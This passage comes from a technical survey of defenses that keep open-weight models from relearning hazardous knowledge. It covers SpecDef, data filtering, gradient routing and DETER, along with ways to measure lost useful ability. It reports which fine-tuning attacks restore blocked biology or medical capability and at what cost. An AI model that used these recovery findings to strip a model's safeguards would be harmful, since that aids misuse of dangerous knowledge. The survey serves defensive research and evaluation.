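SpecDef needs no training and no examples of the harmful task. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on four general tests changed by no more than one percentage point. The main drawback is that altering every layer can double the number of parameters.

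Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defenses by fine-tuning each protected model on about 1,000 of the WMDP biology questions and testing it on 255 others. Most of the models were versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60 percent accuracy at four learning rates. A dash means the model didn't reach 60 percent within the 510-step limit.

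| Defense | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | – | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | – | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RR | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | – | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | – | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| NPO | – | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimization | – | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| SimNPO | – | 63 | 40 | 30 |
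| Filtered pretraining data | not tested | not tested | – | 126 |
| SpecDef | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged |

Most of the defenses appear to work at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest, every defense except SpecDef and data filtering failed within 66 steps. An evaluator who tried only one low rate would have approved seven defenses that fail when the attacker uses a higher one. The filtered model comes from *Deep Ignorance* and isn't a Llama model, so its 126 steps aren't directly comparable with the others.

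The unprotected model started at 48 percent and also had to train to reach 60, so part of what the models learned in these attacks was probably how to answer this kind of question. The attacker's data also made a large difference. RMU kept biology accuracy near 35 percent in Li, Wang and colleagues' test, where the attacker trained on documents for 125 updates. Here, at nearly the same learning rate, an RMU model passed 60 percent in about 40 steps of training on the test's own questions. The two tests used different models, but the number of training steps needed to recover a capability clearly means little unless the tester says what the attacker trained on.

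With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, SpecDef instead made every run diverge within about ten steps at all the learning rates, with accuracy at or below the level of guessing. Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. They treat divergence as a success for the defense because the attacker wants a working model.

They also tried three optimizers that adapt to curvature, which might have been expected to work better. With Muon, the most successful of the three, the model still learned the material when $\alpha$ was 1,000, but training diverged in every run when $\alpha$ was 100,000.

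Too small a factor can make the attack more effective. In a test with the image generator Stable Diffusion, attackers tried to restore its ability to produce nude images. With $\alpha = 100$ in five random layers, the attacked model produced an average of 420 detections of nudity, compared with 311 for a model without SpecDef, though the results varied widely between runs. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ in all 48 targeted layers, it produced none. In a similar test on imitating Van Gogh's style, success at the strongest settings meant that every picture from the fine-tuned model came out black.

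Defenses can also interfere with each other. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef to RepNoise at moderate values of $\alpha$, harmful fine-tuning became easier than with RepNoise alone. They suggest this is because RepNoise protects a model by flattening the loss, and SpecDef makes it steeper again. Combining SpecDef with TAR, however, let SpecDef work at lower values of $\alpha$.

SpecDef's greatest drawback is that it cannot distinguish harmful data from harmless data. It never uses any data, so it makes training diverge for a hospital just as it does for an attacker. It meets two of the three requirements for immunization, since it preserves ordinary performance and resists training on the blocked task, but it fails completely on the third, benign adaptability. People could run and inspect a model released this way, but they could not easily adapt it.

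Rosati and colleagues think SpecDef could still be useful when nobody is attacking, for example to stop users from accidentally weakening a model's safety training when they fine-tune it on harmless data. But it does this by blocking the fine-tuning itself. They hope that later versions will slow learning only on particular data, by inflating the directions along which that data varies. That approach would run into the limit that Zheng and colleagues found for harmful and permitted data that vary along the same directions.

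The protection is weaker against a determined attacker than the table suggests. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast learning under a broad class of defenses that slow convergence, and that the work required grows linearly with the size of the model. In their experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker had to train a model about four times larger when $\alpha$ was 100,000 and about ten times larger when it was 10 million. Making the inflation a hundred times stronger therefore made the attacker's model only about two and a half times larger. They expect the extra work to deter people with little skill or money, but not a government that wants to build a weapon.

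## Keeping the capability out during pretraining

SpecDef and the other methods described so far start from a finished model, which already has features that support the blocked subject. A developer who runs the pretraining can act before those features form. The simplest way is to leave documents about the subject out of the training data. A finer version removes individual words and phrases. The developer can also confine what the model learns about the subject to one part of the network and delete that part afterward, or keep training the model to be bad at the subject while it learns everything else.

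These methods add fairly little to the cost of pretraining if the developer chooses beforehand which subject to block. Applying them to an existing model requires pretraining it again, which costs more than partially rebuilding it with UNDO.

### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about hazardous biology. Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents would be expensive, so they sorted the text in two stages:

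1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92 percent of documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, read the other 8 percent and rejected those it judged hazardous.

The filter used less than 1 percent of the training computation. Its larger drawback is that it also discards harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, and their strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained the key terms. They made up for the missing text by repeating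 some of the rest, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biology questions gives 46 percent accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology showed no overall decline. These models were fairly weak for their size, though, so a stronger one might lose something that these tests couldn't detect.

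The attack trained the models on two passes through the forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected with Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the Circuit Breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the hazardous knowledge, because training on harmless text can't uncover knowledge that isn't in the weights.

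An attacker with the right data can quickly teach one of these filtered models the missing capability. Rosati and colleagues did this by training one on WMDP questions instead of scientific documents.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and showed the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in text it is given. It is weaker evidence of whether the model could help a beginner understand a difficult paper.

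Filtering seems to do little against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had pretrained without toxic text and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere. CIR has the same weakness for a similar reason.

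### Filtering words and phrases

A document filter keeps or removes whole pages, but a page about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about *E. coli*. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving biology, by filtering only the medical tokens. They compared two methods. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but loss masking may still let the model form useful representations of medical words.

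Labeling single words is difficult because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford picked about 600 features that respond to medical content from an existing sparse autoencoder and used them to label a sample of text. They then trained a classifier on those labels that was small enough to run on all the pretraining data.

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

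The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knows at release. Its resistance to fine-tuning improved much less. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after removal as after unlearning with RMU. The multiple was 3 for loss masking and only 1.5 for document filtering.

A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject might also fail to recognize questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it has trained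 on from words it hasn't, and that this is enough for it to refuse.

Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When researchers flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. Larger models then learn the permitted subjects from what remains, but the extra filtering lowers performance on everything to some extent.

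### Recovery cost and model size

Some developers already filter the training data of protein and genome models, which they usually release with open weights. A protein language model reads sequences of amino acids instead of words and learns by predicting hidden amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, using the design of the widely used ESM-2 family. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up less than 5 percent of the sequences.

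The filtered models predicted non-viral proteins about as well as unfiltered ones, but they were worse on viral proteins, and this gap grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and measured how many exaFLOPs of computation (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) each needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Computation to recover |
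|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster per step but need more data overall because they have a larger gap to close. The figures clearly support this up to 650 million parameters, but not between the two largest models. Each token takes about four times as much computation in the 3-billion-parameter model, which alone could account for the whole increase.

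No recovery cost more than $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that collecting the text would be the main obstacle. For proteins, collecting the data is hardly an obstacle, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

### Confining the knowledge to one part of the network

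Filters miss things, and whatever they miss trains the whole model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where in the network the model learns from each piece of text. Training computes an error at the output and sends it backward through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks that signal in chosen places, depending on the text. If $a$ is the output of a layer, the method replaces it with

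$$m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros that the developer picks for this text. The function $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient back through. The sum always equals $a$, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. It affects only the learning, because no error signal flows back through the entries where $m$ is zero.

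Cloud and colleagues noticed that knowledge they hadn't labeled tended to collect in the same place as related knowledge they had labeled, which they call absorption. In one experiment, they routed learning about the single token "California" to one number in the model's representations. Afterward, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. If absorption works for hazardous subjects, documents the classifier overlooked would mostly train the part of the network that the developer plans to delete.

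Shilov and colleagues refined the method, and their version, Selective Gradient Masking, works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the blocked subject. In their larger experiment, this was 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.
2. For text that is clearly about the subject, compute the gradients as usual, then set them to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from this text.
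3. For text that is clearly harmless, set the reserved weights to zero while the model reads it. The rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. For everything else, train the whole network normally.
5. After pretraining, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues used gradient masking to keep biology out of a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which removed only articles labeled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking made the model worse at biology than either filter, while preserving more knowledge of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter. The loss in general knowledge was equivalent to training with 5 or 6 percent less compute.

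They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each one predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or gradient masking. Some of gradient masking's resistance to relearning may have come from the model being slightly worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues compared the gradient-masked model with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early to match its general ability, and the two relearned biology at the same rate in the later part of fine-tuning.

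Its main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep Spanish out. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. A filter that removed only labeled Spanish would have let the model learn from all of those tokens. With their method, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

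In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to models with 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. For example, text on virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. A company can then serve the full model to a trusted laboratory and switch modules off for everyone else. In their main experiment, with four restricted subjects, one GRAM model did about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train.

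When half the training text had no label, GRAM kept the restricted subjects out much better than filtering did. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one partway through training. On the restricted subjects, the filtered model performed as well as the ordinary model did after 85 percent of its training, while the GRAM model performed only as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent.

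When the labels were complete, a simpler arrangement worked nearly as well. The developer filters the data, pretrains one model, and teaches each restricted subject to a separate LoRA adapter that stays private. Before releasing a GRAM model's weights, the developer would delete the GRAM modules, and the remaining model would resist fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model. Roland and colleagues tested this resistance with about half a million tokens per subject, which provides little evidence about a longer attack.

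*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its version directs new learning into adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so it can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

### Suppressing the subject throughout pretraining

Filtering and routing leave a model without knowledge of a subject but still able to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make filtered models harder to teach by adding false documents about biological threats to their training data. At best, this slightly slowed the models' learning of the real material, and it often raised their scores on tests of hazardous biology. The models may have learned enough about the topic from the false documents to guess better.

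Glarou and Jaggi had more success with gradient ascent, the crude unlearning method that makes chosen text less probable. Their method, DETER, applies it repeatedly while the model is still forming:

1. Rank the documents in a collection of educational web pages by medical content, and remove the most medical ones until they make up 20 percent of all tokens.
2. Set aside the most medical of the removed documents, equal to 5 percent of all tokens, as the suppression set.
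3. Pretrain on the filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps take one step that makes the suppression set less probable.

Slightly simplified, the suppression step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\, D_F),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $D_F$ is the suppression set, $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate, and $c$ makes this step larger than an ordinary one. They used $c = 5$ for most models and $c = 3$ for the largest. The extra steps lengthen pretraining by about 2 percent.

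Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. In an early version of their smallest model, sharing the averages raised the loss on biology papers by 25.60, while separating them raised it by only 0.57. Sharing also made the model look far worse at medicine, but nearly all of that extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

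The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on the correct answers to test questions was than for an unfiltered model, so a higher number means a worse model. The last column shows how much text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the attacker needed to match the unfiltered model on other PubMed text.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | PubMed tokens to recover |
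|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER includes document filtering, which accounts for most of its damage to biology performance. The suppression added 2.82 to the medical loss, 0.15 to the biology loss and 0.13 to the loss on general subjects, so it was fairly selective. Before the attack, the RMU model was worse at medicine than the DETER model, but it recovered with a fourteenth as much text.

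The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. It was smaller on medical exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack to 0.08 percent of the pretraining tokens, the DETER model was still worse at these questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. They pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

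### When to start suppressing

Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the suppression later, with the same number of suppression steps and about the same loss on general text. The table shows how many times more fine-tuning each model needed than a filtered one, with the rise in biology loss in brackets.

| Parameters | Suppression from the beginning | Suppression after 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
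| 113 million | 3.1 times (+1.01) | 3.7 times (+1.18) |
| 224 million | 4.1 times (+0.73) | 6.8 times (+0.96) |
| 521 million | 13.5 times (+0.70) | 16.0 times (+1.02) |

Starting late always gave more resistance, but at 521 million parameters starting early gave only about 15 percent less. Glarou and Jaggi conjecture that early in pretraining a model hasn't yet formed separate features for medicine and related subjects. It might, for example, have one broad set of features for scientific writing about living things. Gradient ascent on medical text would then damage features used for many subjects, and ordinary training would have to rebuild them. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner, which would let early suppression act on specifically medical features.

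The conjecture would explain why early suppression does better in larger models. The biology figures fit it less well. If early suppression also suppressed shared features, starting early should harm biology more, but it did less harm at all three sizes. A late start might give more resistance simply because less ordinary training follows to repair the damage. Glarou and Jaggi didn't examine the features themselves. Someone could test the conjecture by measuring how much the updates for medical and biological text overlap at several points in pretraining, and checking whether suppression becomes more selective as the overlap falls.

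### Why the token counts don't compare

*Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to about 300 million tokens and DETER to 2 million, which makes filtering look 150 times better than filtering combined with suppression. But Glarou and Jaggi tested both in the same way and found suppression 20 times better. Four groups have measured filtering alone, and their figures show how much the test matters:

| Study | Filtered model | End of the attack | Tokens of blocked material | Share of pretraining tokens |
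|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Matches unfiltered model on PubMed | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Matches unfiltered model on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million | 2.3 to 2.5% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Two passes through the forget set | 305 million | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Matches unfiltered model on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25 to 0.4% |

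The first two studies define recovery in almost the same words, yet one attacker needed about 900 times as much text as the other, most likely because they had to match different models. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had itself trained on around 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, so the attacker had to make up for most of that training. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages. It was probably not very good at predicting medical papers, so an attacker who trained on such papers could soon catch up.

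A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, isn't enough to teach a model medicine. It may be enough to teach the model the style of medical papers, and learning the style also lowers the loss.

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* measure something different again, the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. They scored their models on questions about hazardous biology rather than on how well the models predicted more text of the same kind, so learning the style of the papers would have helped much less. They also used one learning rate for these attacks, while Glarou and Jaggi chose the best one for each model. To compare the two methods, someone would have to apply both to the same model and run the same attack on each version.

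### Strong in biology and slow to learn the rest

Ideally, a model would be as good at permitted biology as any other but still slow to learn the dangerous part. DETER comes closest so far, but it was somewhat worse at biology than the unfiltered model, and Glarou and Jaggi didn't test how easily a user could improve its biology. A university that fine-tuned the model on ordinary biology might repair features needed for both medicine and the dangerous part, which would weaken the protection.

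Maiwald and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their largest protein model. They fine-tuned the filtered model to predict laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, using only non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33 percent. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still ended up 0.091 ahead, so the filter kept some of its effect, but training on permitted data had restored part of the blocked ability.

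In the same study, Maiwald and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they removed only some families of viruses from the training data. A model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at predicting proteins from those families, and training on other viruses did little to make up for the missing ones. Detailed knowledge of one family seems to require data from that family, while judging whether a mutation is harmful is a more general skill that carries over from other proteins. Developers may therefore have a better chance of keeping a model slow to learn particular facts than slow to learn a skill. Roland and colleagues warn that when the blocked and permitted abilities overlap heavily, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

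The missing experiment for DETER is fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune the protected model on permitted biology until it matched the unfiltered model on that subject, then repeat the PubMed attack. If the attacker still needed about 2 million tokens, the model could be good at biology and still slow to learn medicine. If the attacker needed closer to 0.10 million, the protection would have depended on keeping the model worse at biology.

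## Measuring what useful ability is lost

Protecting a model can reduce its useful ability in three ways. The model may get worse at everything, or only at subjects close to the blocked one. Or it may answer as well as before but become harder for legitimate users to fine-tune. Most developers report scores on a general exam such as MMLU, which can miss the second and third losses entirely.

### General scores

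A developer should measure ability and resistance on the same version of the model, because a ruined model is also hard to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues tried their gradient-sealing method without the term that preserves ordinary performance, and the resulting model scored zero on ordinary tasks even before the attack. After ten passes of the attack, extraction of the forbidden facts was 0.8 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for the full method, so this version would have been their best defense if they had measured only resistance.

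A single benchmark is rarely enough to measure lost ability. BECON lowered scores by half a point on MMLU but by almost five points on ARC. Nguyen and colleagues also measured a loss of 3.7 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and a gain of 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer who reported only MMLU would show almost no loss, and an average of all four would obscure the losses on ARC and HellaSwag because the gain on TruthfulQA would partly offset them.

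Exam scores also depend on both knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. Hossain tested a model protected with TAR on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It scored about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 of the 27 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A user might fix the format with a little fine-tuning, but lost knowledge would probably be harder to restore.

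Even on a well-designed general exam, a large loss in a few areas barely changes the total score because the exam covers so many subjects. Suppose 2 percent of the questions concern subjects closely related to the blocked one, and accuracy on those questions falls by 40 points. The total score then falls by only 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

### Neighboring knowledge

To find local damage, a developer has to test topics at different distances from the blocked one. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, automated this for the WMDP biology questions. They had a language model name the topic behind each question, which gave 584 topics, and then looked up related Wikipedia articles. The same language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, for a total of 352,961 after filtering. For each distance $d$ from the original topic, they computed

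$$\text{ripple}(d) = \text{average accuracy before unlearning} - \text{average accuracy after},$$

using only questions about topics at that distance. The result is a curve instead of a single score. Ideally it is high at the blocked topic and falls quickly to zero.

They measured distance by how similar two articles are in an automatic encoding of their text. This works well for close articles and less well for more distant ones. The articles closest to the one on the 2001 anthrax attacks include those on the weaponization of anthrax and the bacterium itself, while the seventh closest is about a data leak at the genetic testing company 23andMe. But the article closest to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about a music album with the same name.

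Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, and all of them reduced accuracy most on topics close to the blocked ones. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became less related, but with TAR and gradient difference it stayed well below the original however unrelated the topic was. Each method's pattern was nearly the same on three other models, so it seems to depend more on the method than on the model. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation had found only minimal losses for these methods on MMLU, although TAR's developers had reported a loss of more than ten points.

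Accuracy also fell much more on the WMDP questions than on other questions about the same or very similar topics. This helps a biology student, but it suggests that the methods suppress answers to particular questions more than knowledge of the subject. Part of the difference may arise because the other questions were written from Wikipedia articles and probably test more familiar facts.

### Why the damage is local

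Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain this pattern with a simple case. A linear model has learned from many examples, and the developer applies gradient ascent to one of them, $x_f$. For another example $x_q$, they compare the error with that of a model retrained without $x_f$. The extra error is approximately

$$c\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $c$ is the same for every $x_q$. In an invented case with vectors of length 1, a close neighbor has a dot product of 0.8 with the forgotten example and a distant one has 0.1. The neighbor suffers 64 times as much extra error.

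The same pattern appeared in a network trained on handwritten digits. After the network unlearned the digit 9, it lost the most accuracy on the digits whose representations were closest to those of nines.

Training on the retain set repairs only some of this damage. Dolgova and Stich analyzed an unlearning method that trains on the forgotten examples with random labels and on all the retained examples. In their simplified setting, the unlearned model eventually agrees with a retrained model on the retained training examples, but it can still be wrong on new examples close to the forgotten ones. A developer who tests neighboring knowledge on the same text used for the repair could therefore miss the damage.

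The comparison is with a retrained model because some losses are unavoidable. If a model needs certain virology papers to answer a question about vaccines, even perfect removal of those papers will make it worse at answering that question. Only the loss beyond this is due to the unlearning method. For a language model, the comparison would be with an oracle or a filtered model.

### Testing the role of entanglement

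Researchers have long assumed that unlearning damages neighboring knowledge because that knowledge is entangled with the blocked knowledge. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, either of which could have caused the difference in damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both the same and varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

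They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the text. To reduce entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which confines learning about a subject to a small part of the network, but they didn't delete that part afterward. They applied the method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training, depending on the model.

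To check that this worked, they averaged each article's final-layer representations and compared the biology articles with the rest. The two groups moved apart on three statistical measures as the share of masked training rose. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, so they effectively had three models with higher entanglement and three with lower entanglement.

They then used three methods to make every model unlearn biology. The first was a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues, trained on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. For each method, they compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, so the model gave the correct next token about two thirds of its former probability on average. The retain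 cost is how much the loss on other text had risen by then.

| Unlearning method | Retain cost in the least entangled models | Cost for neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Pushing weights away | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower, within the error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The second column compares the least entangled models with the fully entangled one on general text. The third makes the same comparison on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which none of the methods used in training. The 1.3-fold difference is uncertain because the error margins overlap. With RMU, the model with 20 percent masked training did about as well as the least entangled ones, which doesn't fit the trend.

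This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't alter entanglement alone. The most obvious alternative explanation is location. Masking is meant to put biology knowledge in a few known weights, and knowledge stored in one place may be easier to remove however it is represented. The retain cost is also measured from each model's own loss before unlearning, so it leaves out any ability already lost through masked training.

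The choice of unlearning method affected the loss of useful ability far more than entanglement did. The loss was about a hundred times smaller with RMU than with pushing the weights away, while entanglement made at most a fourfold difference. But other researchers have repeatedly reversed RMU with a little fine-tuning, so the smaller loss doesn't make it the better choice. Wybitul and colleagues didn't test relearning, so it's unknown whether their less entangled models also take longer to relearn biology. A small loss of useful ability could mean that the method removed biology cleanly, or that it hid biology without changing the model much.

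### A trade-off in image generators

If entanglement causes the damage, it may limit how well any method can do. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) derived such a limit for text-to-image models in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They proved, roughly, that the more internal activity a concept shares with other concepts, the more a method must disturb those concepts to erase it reliably.

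They collect the activations that a concept produces at one layer and call these its region. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of that region that other concepts also occupy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $\gamma$ the average distance that activations for other concepts move. Then

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. If there is any overlap, perfect erasure with no disturbance is impossible.

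The theorem assumes that erasure must move all of the target's activations by at least a certain distance, and that this movement carries over to other concepts in the shared region. It may not carry over to as many concepts as the formula requires. Horses might share most of their region with donkeys, while nearly all other prompts, such as those about teapots or bridges, fall nowhere near it. The average disturbance could then be small, so the proof needs a further assumption to rule this out. The theorem also bounds changes in activations, which don't always make a picture worse.

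Experiments with 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion did show a trade-off. Averaged over five concepts, no method suppressed more than 90 percent of direct requests while keeping more than 80 percent of the original model's success at drawing neighboring concepts. The most aggressive, STEREO, gave these results:

| Erased concept | Estimated overlap | Some of its neighbors | Neighbors preserved |
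|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel | 31.96% |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx | 27.60% |
| Horse | 0.81 | Donkey, foal, mare | 14.71% |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda | 13.75% |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador | 1.81% |

Neighbor preservation falls steadily as overlap rises, but the choice of neighbors makes this trend less convincing. A labrador is a dog, so a model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't be able to draw labradors, and part of the damage in the 1.81 percent score is intended erasure. The comparison is fairer at the top of the table, because a fortress isn't necessarily a castle. STEREO still lost two thirds of the neighbors there, despite the low overlap.

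Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more concepts, including snakes and cars. Average preservation again fell as the estimated overlap rose, but the effect was much weaker, with a drop from 65.0 percent at an overlap of 0.37 to 58.8 percent at 0.83. The overlap estimates also depend on the step in the drawing process at which researchers take the activations. At an earlier step, the estimate for "castle" was 0.77 instead of 0.27.

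Their most useful idea for measurement is to test unrelated concepts as well as neighboring ones. STEREO preserved 70.8 percent of unrelated concepts on average, but only 18.0 percent of neighbors. The 52.8-point difference is local damage. The 29.2 points lost on unrelated concepts are general damage, which a better general test would have detected. A developer who blocks part of biology can run the same comparison, but must first decide which topics are neighbors to preserve and which belong to the target.

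### Equal outputs, different features

Even thorough tests of what a model can do at release don't show how it will respond to further training. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this for a simple kind of fine-tuning, in which the user freezes the layers that compute features and trains only the prediction head, the final layer that turns features into outputs. People often adapt image classifiers this way.

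Take two models, A and B, that give identical outputs on $N$ examples but compute different features. One might be an unlearned model and the other a retrained one. Update each head by one gradient step on example $i$, and let $F_A^{(i)}$ and $F_B^{(i)}$ be the new outputs on all $N$ examples. Their Proposition 3.1 says that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F_A^{(i)} - F_B^{(i)}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2} = \lVert \Phi_A\Phi_A^\top - \Phi_B\Phi_B^\top\rVert^2 .$$

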